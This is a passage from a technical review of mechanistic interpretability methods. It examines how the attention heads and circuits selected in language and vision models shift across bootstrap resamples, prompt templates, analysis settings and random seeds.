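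Fitting and test sets often share flaws because they share templates. In one of Erramilli's GPT-2 experiments on IOI, the fitting and test banks use different names but the same eight templates. A result that holds in both banks shows that the names weren't responsible, but it could still depend on the wording. Wording clearly affects the behaviour. GPT-2 small preferred the right name on 97.7% of fresh prompts from the original templates, compared with 86.7% of prompts from eight new templates and 57.8% of those from the worst new template.

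Shared templates also make standard errors too small, because prompts from the same template tend to have similar effects. If $m$ prompts come from each template and a share $r$ of the variance lies between templates, $n$ prompts carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With 500 prompts from eight templates and $r = 0.1$, this is about 70. Adding prompts from the same templates helps very little beyond that point. However many the researcher adds, eight templates with $r = 0.1$ never carry more information than 80 independent prompts.

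Dahiya and Blondin report that replacing the selected heads in the separately trained model raised the logit difference by 0.180. The 95% interval runs from 0.110 to 0.248 if they resample only name pairs, and from 0.004 to 0.362 if they resample templates first and then name pairs within each template. The wider interval is more relevant to a claim about new sentences, but it is based on only four templates, and the intervals for the official models are based on three. With three templates, one in nine resamples contains the same template three times, and the bootstrap understates the variance between templates by a third on average. Dahiya and Blondin therefore present both kinds of interval and don't treat either as definitive.

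A better test holds out whole templates or uses prompts written independently of the originals. Dahiya and Blondin wrote 34 IOI prompts with varied syntax and found that the early preference for the repeated name persisted. In the official 160M model, this preference was much stronger than on the original prompts, and the model favoured the correct name on only 2.9% of the new ones. They also used the new prompts to test an intervention on the residual stream, and its effect was in the same direction as on the originals. They did not use them to test the selected heads.

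Rules for filtering prompts also apply to both halves. Erramilli's Qwen experiment used only prompts on which the model already preferred the right colour to the two distractors by a clear margin. About 85% of prompts passed, but on unfiltered prompts the model's most likely next token was the right one only 24% of the time. The eight heads were confirmed on new prompts, but only for choosing among three colours on prompts where the model already does this well. Testing them on the rejected prompts, or on the model's unrestricted output, would require a separate experiment.

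## How the selected heads change with the data

Testing on held-out prompts shows whether a selected set of heads still has an effect on new data, but not whether a researcher with a different dataset would have selected the same heads. Two datasets can differ in three ways, and only one of these differences shrinks as the datasets grow.

| What changes | Example in IOI | Do more prompts remove the disagreement? |
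|---|---|---|
| The sample | Same templates, different names from the same list | Yes, eventually |
| The wording or domain | New templates | Not if the heads have different effects there |
| The corrupted prompt | Three unrelated names instead of swapped names | No, because the score measures a different effect |

In the constructed example from the last section, if only the sample of prompts differed, two researchers who each drew 20 fresh prompts would share about five of their top ten heads (a Jaccard index of about 0.34). With 500 prompts each, they would share about nine (0.83).

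### Circuits from 100 bootstrap datasets

The most systematic study of this question, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026), concerns edges rather than heads. They treat a published circuit as an estimate from a finite sample and ask how much it would vary. They used three tasks (IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than) and three models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version). They found all their circuits with one family of methods, edge attribution patching and its variants with integrated gradients.

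In GPT-2 small, an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean, was often close to 0.5 for exact effects and often exceeded 1 for gradient estimates.

These figures describe single prompts, but a selection rule normally averages over many. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error is 5% of the average if the coefficient of variation is 0.5, and 10% if it is 1. Large variation between prompts therefore doesn't make a circuit unstable if the dataset is big enough.

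The gradient estimates generally had a lower standard deviation than the exact effects, but a higher coefficient of variation because their mean was lower by a larger proportion. If an exact effect has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and its estimate has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.24, the coefficient rises from 0.5 to 1.2. Méloux and colleagues attribute the higher coefficient to approximation noise, but systematic underestimation, for example from saturation, could produce it without any added noise.

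To see how the variation affects a finished circuit, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets, repeated the whole selection on each, and computed the Jaccard index for pairs of circuits. They did the same with new datasets of the same general kind and with paraphrased prompts. They did not paraphrase the prompts for the agreement task, which are very simple.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
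|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
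| Reported average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The averages in the last row cover different tasks. The bootstrap looks even worse on the five combinations with all three figures, where it averages 0.43, compared with 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

GPT-2 small's perfect score on agreement is less impressive than it looks, because with the default settings that circuit has only one edge, so the index can only be 1 or 0. Even the low score of 0.33 is far above chance, since GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by the paper's count and two random sets of 20 would share about 0.01 edges on average.

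Méloux and colleagues also conclude that circuits become less stable in larger models. The bootstrap figures for IOI fit this, at 0.67 for GPT-2 small and below 0.4 for both Llama models. On new datasets, however, the figures for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B are nearly equal (0.88 and 0.86). The comparison also covers only two model sizes, each from a different family, so it can't separate the effect of size from other differences between the models.

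The edge results also do not translate directly into results about heads, because two circuits can connect the same heads differently. Suppose one circuit contains the edges from head A to head B and from head C to the output, and another contains the edges from A to C and from B to the output. They share no edges, so their Jaccard index is 0, yet both use the same three heads. Identical edges imply identical heads, but when agreement on edges is low, agreement on heads may be high or low.

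### Why new datasets agreed more than bootstrap samples

It seems odd that resampling the same prompts should change a circuit more than replacing them. An obvious suspect is the bootstrap itself. When a researcher draws $n$ prompts with replacement from a dataset of $n$, the chance of never drawing a particular prompt is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37$$

so a bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts, and some of them several times. This sounds like a harsher test than drawing a full set of new prompts.

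When a head's score is an average over prompts, two bootstrap datasets give scores that differ about as much as those from two fresh datasets. If the standard deviation across prompts is $\sigma$, the difference between the averages from two fresh datasets of $n$ prompts has variance $2\sigma^2/n$, and the difference between two bootstrap averages has nearly the same variance. The bootstrap imitates the variation between samples by repeating some prompts and dropping others. In the constructed example with 20 prompts, two top-ten lists would share about five heads whether they came from fresh or bootstrap datasets. Repeated and dropped prompts can matter more when the score isn't an average, as with a trained probe.

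Méloux and colleagues define circuit error as the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, it was 0.66 under the bootstrap, 0.15 on new datasets and 0.16 with paraphrases. They interpret the high bootstrap error as a sign that circuits generalise poorly to small variations in the data. But in a separate experiment on fixed data, the default method found a seven-edge circuit with an error of 0.65. The instruction-tuned model had an error of 0.69 both under the bootstrap and on fixed data, and GPT-2 small had 0.11 in both. These similar errors suggest that the high bootstrap error has a cause other than resampling.

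Resampling therefore doesn't seem to have caused the high error. More likely, the new and paraphrased datasets differed from the original in something else, such as size or prompt difficulty, and led to better circuits from the start. The 0.561 figure is good evidence that this kind of analysis can give very different edges from one sample to the next, but it offers little support for the claim that sampling matters more than wording.

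When circuits are small, a difference of one edge also changes the Jaccard index a lot. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an index of 6/8, or 0.75, and two that share four have an index of 0.40. For GPT-2 small on IOI, where the default circuit had 20 edges, an index of 0.67 means that two circuits share 16 edges. In some GPT-2 experiments the indices formed separate clusters. We would expect such clusters if several distinct circuits explained the behaviour equally well, but also if a few borderline edges entered and left the circuit together. Méloux and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

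They also distinguish instability from non-identifiability. A circuit is non-identifiable if other circuits would meet the same criteria even with unlimited data. Their experiments measure instability, some of which might disappear with more prompts or a better estimator.

### Analysis settings can change more than the sample

Méloux and colleagues next kept the data fixed and varied the gradient estimator, the method of combining scores over prompts (sum or median), and the replacement activation (a mean or one from a corrupted prompt). For each model and task, they compared the resulting circuits with a "median" circuit chosen from among them. The table gives the lowest Jaccard index for each combination with enough data. The last column follows from the index and the two sizes.

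| Model and task | Edges in the circuit | Edges in the median circuit | Jaccard index | Shared edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 10 | 28 | 0.086 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 9 | 6 | 0.071 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement | 24 | 25 | 0.531 | 17 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 448 | 7 | 0.016 | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 16 | 26 | 0.355 | 11 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 5 | 20 | 0.042 | 1 |
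| GPT-2 small, agreement | 21 | 1 | 0.000 | 0 |

Some of these circuits are almost disjoint. But the circuit with 448 edges contains all seven edges of the median circuit, so its index of 0.016 is the highest possible for two circuits of those sizes. A low index can mean that two methods identify different edges or heads as important, or only that they keep different numbers of them. To tell which, researchers can compare the same number of top edges or heads from each method, or report how much of the smaller set is in the larger one.

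The table's first row also combines two changes. The researchers built the median circuit using summed scores and mean activations, and the other circuit using median scores and activations from corrupted prompts. When they changed only the replacement activations, the index was 0.571, and the median circuit contained all 16 edges of the resulting circuit. Most of the disagreement in that row therefore came from how they aggregated the scores.

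Most of these settings barely changed the circuit error, even when they changed the edges a lot. For IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama, five of the seven settings produced circuits with an error of 0.69, and these circuits had between 3 and 12 edges. All seven circuits gave different outputs from the full model on more than two-thirds of the prompts, so the results show how unstable poor explanations are, rather than that many good ones exist.

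### Changing the corrupted prompt

Changing how the prompts are corrupted can change which heads are selected, even with unlimited data. In the IOI task, noising identifies the induction heads when the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names, but misses them when it swaps the positions of the original names. A bootstrap over the prompts for either corruption could select nearly the same heads every time without showing that the other corruption selects different ones.

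Méloux and colleagues created corrupted runs of GPT-2 small by adding Gaussian noise to the word embeddings at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The coefficient of variation of the Jaccard index peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2, where some pairs of circuits agreed much better than others. They conclude that the circuit depends on the size of the perturbation, and suggest sweeping the amplitude instead of choosing a single value.

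Sweeping the noise amplitude is sensible, but the location of the peak has little meaning outside this setup, because the same amplitude can disturb a model with small embeddings much more than one with large embeddings. A peak in the coefficient also shows only that agreement is uneven, not that the selected edges differ between weak and strong noise. Comparing circuits from different amplitudes would test that directly. Zhang and Nanda's results with Gaussian noise are another reason to repeat the selection with realistic word substitutions.

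### Heads selected from 20 robot demonstrations

Evidence about how stable head sets are comes from smaller experiments. In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) select heads in models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, then fine-tune only the parts of the model associated with those heads. The language-model component has 144 heads, as many as GPT-2 small.

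Their head score is observational. For each moment in a demonstration, they find the moments in other demonstrations where the head's output was most similar, average the robot's actions at those moments, and compare the average with what the robot did at the original moment. A head scores well if similar outputs go with similar actions.

To test consistency, Mitra and colleagues recorded 40 demonstrations of a robot putting a marker in a mug. They selected heads separately using all 40 demonstrations, each of two random subsets of 20, the first 20 and the last 20.

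| | Top 20 heads | Top 40 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Reported overlap between datasets | 54–82% | 74–90% |
| Shared heads, reading this as a Jaccard index | 14–18 | 34–38 |
| Shared heads expected by chance | 2.8 | 11.1 |

The percentages are consistent with Jaccard indices. They can't be shares of 20 heads, because those would be multiples of 5%. If they are Jaccard indices, even the least similar pair of top-20 sets shared 14 heads.

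Most of these datasets overlap, which makes agreement easier. Each subset lies entirely within the full set, and two random subsets of 20 share ten demonstrations on average. Only the first 20 and last 20 have none in common. Since the lowest overlap for any pair was 54%, even these two must have shared at least 14 of their top 20 heads. This is fairly strong agreement for such small datasets, though all the demonstrations show the same task.

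Chance explains only part of the higher overlap between the top-40 sets. If we subtract the number of heads expected to be shared by chance from both the number of shared heads and the set size, the top-20 sets have 65% to 88% of the possible agreement above chance, and the top-40 sets have 79% to 93%.

The consistency confirms only that the score is repeatable, though Mitra and colleagues take it as confirmation that their method finds the core heads for the task. A score based on the average size of each head's output would probably be repeatable too, even if the heads had nothing to do with markers and mugs.

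### Changes of task and material

The same researchers compared the heads selected for five different robot tasks. Overlap between tasks ranged from 5% to 74%, or 2 to 17 shared heads out of 20 under the same interpretation of overlap. The least similar pair therefore agreed no better than two random sets. The most similar pair, putting a marker in a mug and putting a cube in a bowl, fell within the 54–82% range for different samples of a single task. From that pair alone, a researcher couldn't tell whether the three differing heads reflected a new task or just new demonstrations.

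To support a claim that two tasks use different heads, the selected heads have to differ more between the tasks than between samples of the same task. Similarly, a correlation between the effects of removing heads in two domains, like the one Michel and colleagues found, needs to be compared with the correlation between samples from the same domain.

Even changing the kind of information the model has to look up can change which heads are selected. Tan and colleagues ranked the 448 heads of the language model Qwen3-1.7B by their causal effect on retrieving information from a long text. The heads selected for different kinds of hidden information overlapped substantially, and the overlap was greatest between tests that hid numbers. The heads selected when the text hid UUIDs, which are long identifiers made of random characters, differed more from the rest.

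They responded by keeping every head that any test selected. This is cautious when deciding which heads keep full attention, but an explanation of number retrieval would have to exclude heads that matter only for identifiers.

Tan and colleagues also report that the ranking was stable with about six samples, although the heads' exact ranks remained noisier than the set of selected heads. This is consistent with the constructed example, in which 20 prompts were too few, because very few prompts can be enough to separate a small group of heads when their effects are much larger than those of the other heads.

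### Heads that recur across reasoning questions

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, selected a separate set of heads for each of 32 arithmetic word problems. They wanted to know which heads carry information from written-out reasoning (a "chain of thought") to the answer in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with 336 heads. Their procedure for each question was:

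1. Run the model on a prompt that leads it to reason step by step, and on another that leads it to answer at once.
2. Take one head's output at one word of the reasoning and insert it into the direct-answer run, at the point where the model is about to answer.
3. Measure how far this moves the answer towards the one from the reasoning run.
4. Average the results over words of the same grammatical type, keep the top three heads for each type, and merge them into one set.

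The movement was measured by the divergence between the model's output probabilities in the two runs and by the recovery of the right answer's logit margin over its closest competitor. Repeats of the experiment used outputs from the reasoning about a different question, and random vectors as a control. The sets averaged about 12 heads.

| Source of inserted output | Metric | Distinct heads over 32 questions | Most frequently selected |
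|---|---|---|---|
| Same question | Divergence | 94 | L14H10, 21 times |
| Same question | Margin | 99 | L14H10, 23 times |
| Different question | Divergence | 90 | L14H10, 26 times |
| Different question | Margin | 89 | L14H10, 24 times |
| Random vectors | Divergence | 175 | L12H5 and L13H1, 8 times each |
| Random vectors | Margin | 186 | Three heads, 7 times each |

One head is selected for most questions, but the sets vary widely. In the first row, the next most frequent heads were L22H7, selected 16 times, and L10H6, selected 15 times. The 32 sets contained 94 distinct heads. Drawing 12 heads at random from the whole model for each question would have given about 230, so the selections are clearly concentrated, but 94 is still nearly eight times the size of a typical set.

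Much of this variation is to be expected, because each set depends on a single question. A ranking averaged over all 32 questions might be stable, but Dura and colleagues did not test this by bootstrapping. They also kept three heads per grammatical type and acknowledge that they didn't test other numbers.

The selected heads also depend on the metric and the source of the inserted outputs, even when the question stays the same. The sets selected by the two metrics had a mean Jaccard index of 0.564. When the inserted outputs came from a different question, the index with the original sets was 0.411 under divergence and 0.442 under the margin metric. On average, only about seven heads were selected with both sources. L14H10 was selected slightly more often when the source was a different question, which suggests that its effect doesn't depend on the particular numbers or names in the problem.

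### Why heads near the cutoff move most

Suppose a head's true effect is $\mu$, its score has a normal error with standard error $s$, and a head needs a score above $c$ to be selected. Its chance of selection is

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - c}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two independent samples disagree about the head with probability $2p(1-p)$, because either one can select it while the other leaves it out.

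| Distance from the cutoff, in standard errors | Chance that two samples disagree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.3% |

The total disagreement depends on how many heads have scores close to the cutoff. Head scores often fall steeply at the top of a ranking and then flatten out, so a large $k$ can put the cutoff among dozens of nearly equal heads. Mitra and colleagues explain the disagreement between their top-20 sets this way, as heads ranked about 15th to 25th often had similar scores. If a ranking has a clear gap after the 12th head, choosing $k = 12$ will give a more stable set than $k = 20$. But searching for such a gap uses the data to choose $k$, so researchers should repeat the search in every resample.

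The spread of scores across heads matters for the same reason. Mitra and colleagues compared two token positions for reading the heads' outputs in one of their models. The coefficient of variation across heads was 0.05 at one position and 0.47 at the other, and they chose the second. A high coefficient helps here because it measures differences between heads, whereas in the work on edges it measured one edge's variation between prompts, which makes selection harder.

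Exact ties can hide this kind of instability. In one comparison of two model checkpoints, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* reports a Jaccard index of 0.666 for the top ten heads on one set of data and 0.554 on another. But many heads had the same score, and the agreement fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random. If code always breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered head, two selections can match because of the numbering rather than the model. Any bootstrap study of heads should therefore break ties at random.

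### The proposed 0.8 standard

Méloux and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a circuit also report how much it varies under resampling. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean pairwise Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets, and say the field would have to discuss the threshold before adopting a principled one. Across their eight combinations of model and task, only the circuit with a single edge meets this threshold under the bootstrap.

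A threshold of 0.8 is demanding but achievable for top-20 sets of heads. Two sets that share 18 heads have an index of 0.82, and two that share 17 have 0.74. For top-5 sets, sharing four heads gives only 0.67, so at least 40% of pairs would have to be identical for the mean index to reach 0.8. But two random sets of 130 heads from GPT-2 small have an index of about 0.82. A single threshold is therefore strict for small sets and far too lenient for very large ones. Reporting the chance level next to the index would make this visible.

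The standard also covers only the kind of variation present in the resamples. To test a claim about new wording, researchers can resample whole templates, as Dahiya and Blondin did for effect sizes, and repeat the selection on each resample.

### What selection frequencies add

The mean Jaccard index gives one number for the whole set. A selection frequency gives one for each head, namely the share of resamples in which the head made the list. If $S_b$ is the set selected from resample $b$ out of $B$, then

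$$f_h = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}[h \in S_b]$$

where the term inside the sum is 1 if the set contains head $h$ and 0 otherwise. Two such sets share about $\sum_h f_h^2$ heads on average. Very different patterns of frequencies can produce the same total.

In one model, the same 16 heads might be selected in every resample, with the other four places going to different heads each time. In another, 25 heads might each be selected in 80% of resamples. Any two top-20 sets share about 16 heads in both models, for a Jaccard index of about 0.67. But only the first model has a stable core that a researcher could study with some confidence. In the second, a published list of 20 would leave out five heads that are just as well supported.

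Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may have this first structure. Their index counts every edge equally, so it could hide a stable "functional core" inside a changing periphery. They give some relevant frequencies for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, based on 330 circuits from many combinations of data and settings. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared. Of these, 231 were in at least 10% of the circuits and 94 in at least 30%, while just four of the listed frequencies exceed 80%. (A figure caption gives the number above 80% as seven.)

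Three of those four edges involve only MLPs and the output. The fourth, from head L9H9 to the output, was in 83.9% of the circuits, so L9H9 was in at least that many. It could have been in more through other edges. This is consistent with a small core, but the frequencies reflect changes in both data and method. Only frequencies from resampled data, with the method fixed, would show how much of the core is robust to sampling error.

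Even a high selection frequency has to be compared with a baseline. *Characterize Then Distill (2026)* uses a binomial test, with a Bonferroni correction for 1,600 heads, to check whether heads recur across texts more often than chance. In a similar test on the 32 arithmetic questions, with about 12 of 336 heads selected for each, a head would need only seven selections to pass. But several heads in the control with random vectors were selected seven or eight times, more often than a uniform draw would predict, presumably because the output is sensitive to any disturbance of those heads. The control is therefore a better baseline than the binomial formula, and L14H10's 21 selections are well above it.

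Some heads consistently sharpen or flatten the model's output probabilities, so they can score highly at any point in a text and recur in every resample. To check for this, *Characterize Then Distill* also runs the scoring procedure at points where the model has nothing to decide. This control ranking and the main ranking shared none of their top 16 heads and only one of their top 40, so these heads did not account for the result.

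Selection frequencies from a bootstrap also reflect chance effects in the original dataset. In the constructed example with 20 prompts, the inert head that scored highest by chance would make the top ten in about half of the bootstrap samples, because its bootstrap scores centre on its inflated original score rather than its true effect of zero. A selection frequency of 50% therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance that the head matters.

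Measuring how often two heads are selected together can help identify interchangeable heads. If a procedure keeps only one of two interchangeable heads, each may have a selection frequency of 50%, just like two unrelated borderline heads, but the two are almost never selected together. The same pattern can occur when either of two heads could take the last place in a top-k list, so the researcher still has to ablate both heads together to distinguish the two cases.

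## How the selected heads change with the random seed

Two researchers can use the same prompts, target metric and scoring method and still select different heads, because training a model and selecting its heads often involve random numbers. A random seed is the starting value from which a computer generates those numbers. Repeating the experiment with a different seed tests only how much the selected heads depend on the random choices that the seed controls.

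### Three kinds of seed

| Seed | What changes | What stays fixed | Does an index refer to the same head? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Sampled prompts, or the starting point of trained probes and gates | The model | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Starting weights of new layers, order of examples, dropout | The pretrained weights | Yes, because every run starts with the same heads |
| Pretraining | All starting weights, and usually the order of the training text | The architecture and dataset | No |

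Varying the selection seed tests whether a procedure finds the same heads again in the same model. Varying the fine-tuning seed tests whether models that start from the same pretrained weights come to depend on the same heads. Varying the pretraining seed tests whether models trained from scratch develop equivalent heads, which matters when applying a finding about GPT-2 small to other models.

Differences between the heads selected in two models have to be compared with differences between repeated selections in one model. Suppose the top-20 sets from two fine-tuning runs share 12 heads. If two selections in one of the fine-tuned models share only 13, the fine-tuning seed made little difference. If they share 19, most of the disagreement comes from fine-tuning.

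### Identical sets from identical prompts

Some selection procedures use no random numbers. For example, patching every head of a fixed model on a fixed list of prompts gives the same scores each time, apart from rounding errors. Repeating this with five seeds selects the same heads each time, so the agreement is not evidence that the selection is robust.

Li and colleagues ran BUC, their greedy search with removal and recovery tests, on the same Pythia-410M model with five seeds for each order of the Bs and Cs in their prompts. When the Bs came first, when the Cs came first, and when the two alternated, all five seeds gave the same set of heads. This was inevitable because each of these orders allows only one prompt with 150 Bs and one with 50, so the 48 prompts in each group were identical. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the matching sets don't test stability on new prompts. The evaluation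 batches also repeated these prompts, so they weren't a held-out test for these orders.

In the random order, the seed changes the arrangement of the symbols. The count effect had a standard deviation of 0.097 across seeds there, compared with zero in the other three orders. The paper lists the selected heads for three of the five seeds:

| Heads | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H2, L14H7, L15H10, L17H3, L19H14 | Selected | Selected | Selected |
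| L19H6 | Selected | Selected | – |
| L12H14 | – | Selected | Selected |
| L16H1, L16H14 | Selected | – | – |

The Jaccard index between the selected sets is 6/9 for seeds 0 and 1, 5/9 for seeds 0 and 2, and 6/7 for seeds 1 and 2. This is strong agreement, since random sets of eight and seven heads from the model's 384 would share only 0.15 heads on average. Five heads are selected with every seed, and three of them (L10H2, L15H10 and L17H3) are the only heads selected for the alternating order.

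Some of the disagreement arises because the three sets differ in size, with eight, seven and six heads. Seed 1's seven heads include all six of seed 2's, so the index of 6/7 for this pair is the highest possible for sets of those sizes.

Because the seed only draws new arrangements of symbols, it produces the same kind of sampling variation as drawing new prompts, and larger batches should reduce it. Li and colleagues give a bound for the first stage of their search, which shortlists heads by how much their direct contribution to the logits differs between the two groups of prompts. Let $\nu$ be a bound on how widely this difference spreads across prompt pairs, $n$ the number of independent pairs and $|\mathcal{H}|$ the number of heads. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every head's estimated difference is within

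$$\eta = \nu\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

of its true value. When this holds, the shortlist is correct if the true scores of the last head on it and the first head off it differ in size by more than $2\eta$. For 384 heads, 48 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, $2\eta$ is about $1.27\nu$. Two neighbours in the middle of a ranking of 384 heads are unlikely to be that far apart, and even a gap of $0.1\nu$ would require about 7,700 pairs. But the guarantee covers the entire shortlist of 192 heads, many of which may have almost no effect. Heads with much larger scores can stay on the list with far fewer prompts.

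### Random samples of images

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests how a head ranking changes with the random sample of images. Writing in an image can mislead CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For example, CLIP labels a photo of a cat as a goose when the word "Goose" appears over it. Liu and colleagues wanted to find the heads that read such text.

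One study trained a sparse transcoder, a network that splits each head's output into many separate features. For each feature, the study computed the average similarity of the images that activated it most. This average is high for a feature that responds to cats and low for one that responds to lettering, because lettering appears in images that otherwise have little in common. The study selected heads whose features had an unusually low average similarity for their layer.

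To see how many images the score needs, the study drew random subsets of the ImageNet validation set, using three seeds for each subset size, and re-ranked the heads on each one. With 1,000 to 2,000 images, the Spearman correlation between rankings was at least 0.90 for every pair of seeds in both CLIP models tested. Larger subsets improved the ranking only modestly.

Agreement between small subsets is more informative than agreement between large ones, because large subsets have more images in common. The validation set has 50,000 images, so two random subsets of 2,000 share only about 80 images, while two subsets of 25,000 share about half of theirs. Subsets of 50,000 drawn without replacement are identical, so changing the seed has no effect.

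A ranking can be stable and still predict causal effects poorly. Liu and colleagues also suppressed each head separately and measured how much this improved the model's recognition of objects in images with misleading text. With 50,000 scoring images, the Spearman correlation between the ranking and this improvement was 0.71 in the smaller model and 0.40 in the larger one.

The choice of image collection can matter far more than the sample drawn from it. In a test with 2,500 scoring images, adding text from a set of only five words reduced the correlation with the causal effect from 0.61 to 0.17 in the smaller model, and from 0.28 to zero in the larger one. Drawing new samples from a single collection would not reveal this problem. The seeds changed only the scoring images, and retraining the transcoder from different starting weights might also change the ranking.

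### Fine-tuning seeds in BERT

In an early study of fine-tuning seeds, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, looked for the parts of BERT that matter for nine language tasks from the GLUE benchmark. They fine-tuned the model five times for each task, with a different random initialisation of the final, task-specific layer each time. They then pruned each fine-tuned model:

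1. Compute the gradient score of Michel and colleagues for every head, and a similar score for every MLP.
2. Remove the 10% of heads and the one MLP with the lowest scores.
3. Repeat while the model keeps at least 90% of its original performance.
4. Continue with heads alone, then with MLPs alone, under the same condition.

The surviving heads are the selected set. To measure how well the five sets for a task agreed, Prasanna and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters that corrects for chance. Here each seed acts as a rater that either keeps or prunes each head. For five seeds there are ten pairs. Let $\bar P$ be the share of pairs that agree about a head, averaged over all heads, and let $p$ be the overall share of heads that survive. Then

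$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

where $P_e$ is the agreement expected if every seed kept heads at random. A head that survives under all five seeds contributes 1 to the average, one that survives under four contributes 0.6, and one that survives under three contributes 0.4. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level.

Kappa was between 0.15 and 0.32 for all nine tasks. The table converts these values into more familiar measures, assuming that each run keeps half of BERT's 144 heads.

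| Kappa | Pairs of seeds that agree about a head | Heads shared by two sets of 72 | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 36 | 0.33 |
| 0.15 | 57.5% | 41 | 0.40 |
| 0.32 | 66% | 48 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 100% | 72 | 1.00 |

The agreement was better than chance, but a researcher with a single fine-tuned model would have had little idea which heads another run would keep. Prasanna and colleagues also report that the five sets were not significantly similar under Cochran's Q test. This result adds little, because the test compares only the number of heads that survive under each seed. It would show no difference between two seeds that kept equal numbers of entirely different heads.

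Much of the instability comes from heads having similar scores. At any stage of pruning, most heads had low scores, and Prasanna and colleagues conclude that many could be removed with about equal success. Small differences between runs can then decide which heads survive. Prasanna and colleagues interpret the low kappa as a sign that the selected heads depend more on the random initialisation than on what the pretrained weights are useful for. But kappa depends only on which heads survive, so it doesn't distinguish fine-tuned models that work differently from nearly identical models in which a few close scores are ordered differently. Correlating the raw scores between seeds would help to distinguish these cases.

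For most tasks, the heads and MLPs that survived under all five seeds contained about 10–26% of the model's weights, and these small subnetworks lost only about 10 performance points on average. If half the heads survived at random in each run, only one in 32 would survive all five, but this isn't directly comparable with the 10–26% because MLPs hold about two-thirds of the weights in each BERT layer. Still, the result suggests that a core of components stays the same while the rest of the selection changes with the seed.

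When Prasanna and colleagues retrained random subnetworks of the same size as the selected ones, they mostly performed as well. The selection therefore identifies heads that one fine-tuned model uses, but a model without some of them can often learn to use others.

A claim that a training method changes the important heads needs a comparison with runs of the same method that differ only in their fine-tuning seed. The two reinforcement-learning checkpoints in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, one dense and one sparse, shared almost none of their top ten heads. Without a second run of the same method, we can't tell how much of that difference came from sparsity and how much would have appeared from changing the seed alone.

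### Why head indices don't carry over to a retrained model

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping all the weights of heads 3 and 7 in the same layer would not change the function the model computes. Each layer of GPT-2 small has about 479 million equivalent orderings of its 12 heads, and the random starting weights determine which one training produces. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, therefore argues that there is no reason to expect a head with a given index to do the same job in two separately trained models.

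Comparing head indices can make identical mechanisms look different. Suppose a behaviour depends on 20 heads in a model with 12 heads per layer, four in each of layers 7 to 11. A second model with the same mechanism in the same layers, but with the heads in each layer randomly ordered, would share only 6.7 of the 20 indices on average. Fine-tuned copies of one model avoid this problem because they inherit the same ordering.

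Researchers can't directly compare heads' output vectors across models, because two models may represent the same information in different directions of the residual stream. Attention patterns are easier to compare because the weight $A_{ij}$ always describes attention from token $i$ to token $j$, so models with the same tokenizer produce comparable matrices on the same text.

### Matching heads by attention pattern

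Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used attention patterns to look for matching heads in models that differed only in their pretraining seed, which they call refits. They trained 1,210 models in 26 configurations, which varied the number of layers, the number of heads and which of two optimisers was used. Of these configurations, 24 had two, four or eight layers, with 50 refits each, and two were GPT-2 small, with five refits each. Half of the 24 smaller configurations had no MLPs.

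For each head $h$ in one refit, the anchor, the procedure is:

1. Run the anchor and another refit on 100 varied prompts and record every attention pattern.
2. On each prompt, compute the cosine similarity between the pattern of $h$ and that of every head in the same layer of the other refit.
3. Average each similarity over the prompts and keep the highest average, which belongs to the best match.
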